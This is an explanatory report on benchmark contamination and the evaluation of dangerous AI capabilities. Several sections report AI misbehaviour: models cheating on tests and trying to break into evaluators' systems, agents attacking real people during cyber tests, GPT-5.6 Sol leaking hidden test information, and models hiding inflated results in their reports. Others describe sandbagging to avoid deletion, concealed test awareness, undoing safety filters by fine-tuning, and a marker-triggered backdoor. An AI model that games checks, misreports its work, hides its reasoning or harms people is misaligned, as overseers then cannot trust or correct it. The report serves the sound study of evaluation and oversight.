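Luo and colleagues tried to measure such leaks by asking models trained on old text about 1,744 historical events, including many from after each model's cutoff. By a lenient standard, the chat version of talkie showed knowledge of 53.3 percent of the events up to 1930 and 0.9 percent of later ones. The 0.9 percent figure understates the leak, because the model fails to recall much of what it has read. If it recalled leaked events as readily as older ones, about 1.7 percent of the later events would have been in its training text.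 The true share could be higher, because the model probably recalls leaked events less readily, since they would appear in fewer documents, or lower, because the lenient standard may have counted some good guesses.

One version of TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from leaked text. Both leaks were traced to later volumes of journals founded before 1913, which had passed the filter because library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began.

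Modern material can also enter after pretraining. To turn talkie into a chatbot, its makers first used old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and cookbooks. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this shaped its behaviour, and report that the smaller version talked in listicles afterwards. Transcription can also introduce modern material, because modern AI systems that read scanned pages sometimes add modern facts to the text.

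The TypewriterLM team was stricter and trained only on answers that used words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude still wrote many of the questions, and a language model helped choose which answers to keep, so some modern influence may remain.

How much a small leak matters depends on the experiment. A small leak could hardly change talkie's HellaSwag score. But Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A single misdated physics journal in the training data could ruin that test.

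### From these models to the largest ones

Bordt and colleagues think leaked questions probably no longer matter in many recent models, because these models train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla amount. This is more convincing for small models than for the largest. Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for its size. If Llama 3 405B trained on the same text, it saw about 37 tokens per parameter, less than twice the Chinchilla amount. In the experiment where the leak's effect disappeared completely, the model trained on a further five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. By the weight-decay estimate, Llama 3 405B had forgotten only the first tenth of its training text, so a leak in the rest could still matter.

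In an analysis cited by Bordt and colleagues, Meta estimated that overlap with the training data might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. But the overlapping questions were not chosen at random, and questions that appear on many web pages may be easier to begin with.

The studies also put most of their leaks into pretraining, but leading models go through long later stages of training. Text from those stages comes last, so its effect has the least time to fade. However, a strong model has less to gain from a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to show how memorization and real reasoning interact. The direction of their results should hold in larger models, since studies at several model sizes have all found that more copies of the leaked text raise scores and more clean text dilutes the effect. Specific thresholds,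 such as 100 copies, probably won't carry over.

Old-text models are instead limited by the amount of text available. The talkie team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than today's leading models, so it could show that a certain kind of generalization is possible, but not how much of a leading model's performance depends on it.

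A developer could run the insertion experiment on its largest model without training a second one. It would choose some unpublished questions at random, insert them into the training data a known number of times, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the questions it held back. The makers of Apertus, an open model, have inserted test passages to study memorization. Leaving text out costs more because it takes another training run, but some researchers have left out hazardous material to find out whether this makes a model less dangerous.

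## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and they explain these decisions in safety reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached that level in AI self-improvement.

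### Two errors and their costs

If the answers to a test of dangerous capabilities have leaked, an evaluator may mistake a high score for a real capability. The developer then restricts a model that poses little danger, and biologists and security engineers lose a useful tool. False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. A leak can hide a later danger, too. If a model scores 90 percent from memory, a successor that has learned the subject can gain at most 10 points, which looks like slow progress.

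The evaluator may also make the opposite error and dismiss a real capability as leakage. The developer then releases the model without the safeguards it needs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards later, but one that has published the model's parameters can't recall the copies.

Missing a real danger usually costs more than a false alarm, which changes how much evidence an evaluator needs. Let p be the probability that the capability is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Taking precautions has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and dismissing the score has an expected cost of p × M. Precautions are the cheaper choice when

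p > F / (F + M)

If M is 20 times F, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. An evaluator could then think that a high score probably comes from leaked answers and still be right to recommend precautions.

Developers have reasoned similarly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's decision to turn on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. But if the threshold is very low, almost every capable model will exceed it, and the test will no longer help developers distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Evaluators still need controls that can push p well above or well below the threshold.

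### When recall is enough

An evaluator should count recalled hazardous knowledge as a capability, because a dangerous procedure that a model recites from a paper in its training data works just as well as one it invented. Recalled answers spoil a mathematics benchmark because the evaluator wants to know how the model will do on new problems, but someone who wants to cause harm may be satisfied with an old answer.

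A model may have memorized that the answer to a multiple-choice question is B without being able to state the underlying fact in a conversation, let alone apply it. Such memories can be narrow. The Hubble models, for example, had trouble with WinoGrande questions that had been reformatted.

The evaluator has to find out whether the model still shows the knowledge when the format changes. They can shuffle or remove the answer options, ask for an explanation, or set a harmless task that requires the same knowledge. Even if the model passes these tests, its knowledge may add little to what a search engine offers. To measure how much it adds, an evaluator would give the same task to people who have the model and to people who have only the internet.

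### Biology questions that models answer unread

WMDP-Bio is a widely used public benchmark of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote the questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The benchmark has been online since March 2024, so crawlers can collect its files. Crawlers can also collect the many papers that use it to test ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models. *Deep Ignorance* prints several of the questions with their answers.

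O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score well above chance without leaked test data or any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest option gives 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When they then showed three models the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent.

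A model that had memorized the benchmark could also recognize the right option without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 as a control for this because its stated training cutoff is December 2023, three months before the benchmark's release. It did best of the three models. Stated cutoffs are not always accurate, but this result and the success of the longest-option rule make clues in the wording the likelier explanation.

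All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so they were probably using the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and called the other 868 "robust". That label is a little too strong, because by subtraction Llama 3.3 must have answered 33.5 percent of the robust questions correctly without seeing them. A score in the mid-thirties on this set is therefore little evidence of biological knowledge.

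They also made a 1,076-question version, scored much like ARC and HellaSwag, in which the model never sees the options side by side. This prevents the model from comparing options, but it wouldn't expose a model that had memorized the questions with their full answers; doing so would take a private set of matched questions.

Both versions test only factual knowledge. Other evaluations come closer to testing practical skill. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions combine text with images.

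### Training without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues designed these tests for a larger experiment on whether a model trained without hazardous text would lack dangerous knowledge, and whether it would stay that way.

They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model draw up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP-Bio. The strong version deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. The weak version did the same for most of the training. In the final stage, however, a second program reviewed the flagged documents and deleted only about half as many. The team replaced what it had deleted, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. These are the models' scores on WMDP-Bio, in percent:

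| Training data | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |

On the robust questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing. The remaining margin could come from shortcuts, since Llama 3.3 did about as well without the questions. When the options weren't shown together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering made no clear difference to scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

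The filter might also have deleted multiple-choice exercises, leaving the models with too little practice in the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had closed the gap between older and newer models with such practice. That it didn't close the gap here is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

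The team then fine-tuned the models on the documents behind the list of terms, to see how much text would restore the knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers apply after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous subjects. It soon stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, which can't have taught it the biology. The knowledge must therefore have been in the model all along, so a low score before the fine-tuning would have misled an evaluator.

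Models trained on filtered data still did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, so web search could give them much of the information the filter had removed. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting test scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The false text is very unlikely to have taught the models the right answers, so the team suspects that it made them better at exploiting clues in the questions. If so, a higher score on the test may not reflect more knowledge of biology.

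Filtering was probably easier here than it would be in practice, because the filter's terms came from the documents used in the fine-tuning attack, which were collected to match WMDP-Bio. A developer who wants to remove a real hazard has no such list of all the relevant terms.

### Later work on removal

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of only about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered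 models scored around chance.

*Bergson* (2026) describes software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data. Its developers trained O'Brien's strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP-Bio documents, and then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on the robust questions. Removing the tokens that the software singled out raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens removed at random. Pasteur made a similar check when he sowed the germs from his cotton wool.

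In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) question how long the effect of filtering lasts. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model. They estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would also cost less than $100.

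That figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The sequences filtered out of a protein model's training data may be much easier to find, so filtering probably protects some kinds of model better than others.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. While pretraining a model on filtered text, they also trained it to give medical text a lower probability. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

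*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the hazardous text. During fine-tuning, the model learns to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, and to refuse the same questions without it. Users never see the marker. An evaluator who tested the model without the marker could get a low score even though the model had the knowledge.

### Security challenges with published solutions

Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges, which come from contests for security specialists. The model gets access to a deliberately vulnerable program and has to break in and find a hidden string of characters, the flag. After a contest, participants often publish explanations of their solutions, and these can end up in the training data.

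An evaluator can give each challenge a new flag before the test. A model that has memorized only the old flag will then submit the wrong string, which reveals the leak. A model that has memorized the published explanation can still follow it to the new flag. Its success is poor evidence that it can find unknown flaws, but it could still do harm, because attackers often exploit known flaws in software that nobody has updated. The evaluator should therefore report results on old and newly written challenges separately, since they measure different dangers.

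Models can also get access to the answers during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, uses an automated monitor to look for this. UK AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower limits because it may miss some cases.

One of UK AISI's cyber challenges had been set up wrongly and was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Evaluators could include a few impossible challenges on purpose as a control. Nobody can solve them honestly, so evaluators could treat any success as proof that the answer had leaked or the model had cheated.

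Internet access poses a harder problem. UK AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs during the summer of 2026, agents used it to act against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its work that autumn, the institute restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them.

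Restricting internet access also keeps models from looking up solutions. But it takes away tools that an attacker would have, so a low score may understate the danger. Spallanzani's sealed flasks had a similar fault, because sealing them kept out fresh air as well as microbes. An evaluator could avoid this problem by giving the model an offline library of manuals and general security references that leaves out the solutions.

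### A training method the models hadn't seen

Evaluations of AI research ability estimate how much of an AI developer's work a model could take over. The worry is that models able to improve AI with little human help could speed up progress beyond anyone's control.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release. METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Searching the training data would not have revealed either case. METR had access to the model's full written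 reasoning, though OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities had also become harder to measure.

Epoch AI ran an experiment closer to original research, in which models tried to match a recent human invention that they couldn't have read about (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access.

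The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the new method achieved:

share = (new method's result − existing method's result) / (SDPO's result − existing method's result)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have a share of 15 percent.

On a generous reading, Sol's share was 35 percent. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from running almost the same experiment repeatedly and keeping the best result. When Epoch AI compared results after equal training time and left out the gains from repetition, Sol's share fell to 15 percent. Owen's full report puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, which the summary treats as no improvement. The improvement Sol did achieve seems to have come from older methods it had access to.

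Both models made their results look better than they were. Their working notes show they knew that repetition would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Anyone relying on these reports would have overestimated the models' research ability, even though neither model had seen the answer.

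While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its report, but it had searched the code it was given for the word "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

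Giving Fable 5 the paper served as a positive control. If the models had scored low only because they lacked the idea, the paper should have been enough. They evidently also had trouble turning a known idea into a working method.

An evaluator could easily make either error with GPT-6 Astra's score. Without the record of its search, the score would have looked like a discovery. But dismissing the score entirely would also be wrong, because a model that can rebuild much of a published method from memory could be very useful to a developer, even though it wouldn't be inventing anything.

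The experiment has only one task, and Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match a successful paper with the same computing time, so the study needs a human comparison before its results can be used to rank models against people. It will also need a new paper for each generation of models, since this one stopped being an unseen problem within months.

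### Models that recognize a test

Information about the tests themselves can also leak. A model that has read about an evaluation may realize that it is being tested and behave differently. If it holds back on purpose, its score understates what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out every correct answer and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

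Suspicion of being tested has become common among models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such evaluations test how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do, so the figure may differ for tests of dangerous capabilities. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that many of the properties that make a model easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

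A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43 percent of the conversations reached that level, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

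*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives some evidence of how awareness of being tested biases results. A model did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. For that model, ordinary tests would have made its behavior look better than it was.

Reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it has recognized an evaluation. IAPS cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a similar case in which Mythos's written reasoning showed no trace of such awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity.

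### Leaked tests or good guesses?

A model can recognize a test because its training data included material about it. Researchers publish their scenarios, discuss them in blog posts and sometimes post whole transcripts. A model could learn the names, the wording and the behavior the test measures from these pages, and canary strings help developers remove only some of them.

A model can also infer that it is being tested from clues such as an oddly convenient temptation or a file called "grader.py". Hobbhahn reports that models have searched for files with that name. He also reports that test awareness was 1 to 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Since this kind of training consists of graded tasks, it may teach a model to expect a grader even if it has never read about one. But these were different models, so the comparison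 doesn't show whether the training caused the difference.

If a model recognizes a test because it has read about it, the evaluator can write a new one and keep it private. If the model recognizes the test from clues, a private test with the same clues will be just as easy to recognize, so the evaluator has to make the situation more realistic.

To find out why a model suspects it is being tested, an evaluator could measure how often it does so in three settings. Suppose it does so in 90 percent of published tests, 80 percent of newly written tests that are equally realistic, and 30 percent of ordinary conversations with users. The 10-point difference between published and new tests would estimate the effect of leaked scenarios. The 50-point difference between new tests and ordinary conversations would come from clues in the tests or from training on general text about how evaluators work.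 To separate these two causes, a developer could train two small models, one with articles about AI testing in its training data and one without.

Without the rate for real conversations, a high rate of suspicion in tests doesn't show that a model can tell the two apart. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 percent of real conversations, it would not be able to distinguish them from tests at all. If it did so in 48 percent, its suspicion would only double the odds that it was in a test.

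Models have mistaken real targets for part of a test, with serious results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the UK AISI incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The paper recommends treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

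### What a developer should report

Before a developer attributes a high score to leaked answers, it should report the model's scores on unpublished questions of matched difficulty and on questions newer than its training data. For a multiple-choice test, it should also report the score when the model sees only the options. It should say whether the model had internet access, how many answers the model looked up or stole, and what the score is with and without them. Even if these checks point to recall, the leak justifies relaxing safeguards only if the developer also shows that the model can't explain or apply what it remembers.

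A low score needs other evidence to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a refusal can hide knowledge. It should also repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on relevant text, and test the model with the documents and tools an attacker would have. The test needs a positive control, such as a person or another model that can solve the same tasks in the same setup, because everyone scores zero on a broken test. The developer should also report how often the model suspected a test, both in the evaluation and in ordinary use, and whether the score rises when researchers suppress that suspicion.

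The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If it fails all of 300 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. An attacker can also try again, and a model that succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20.
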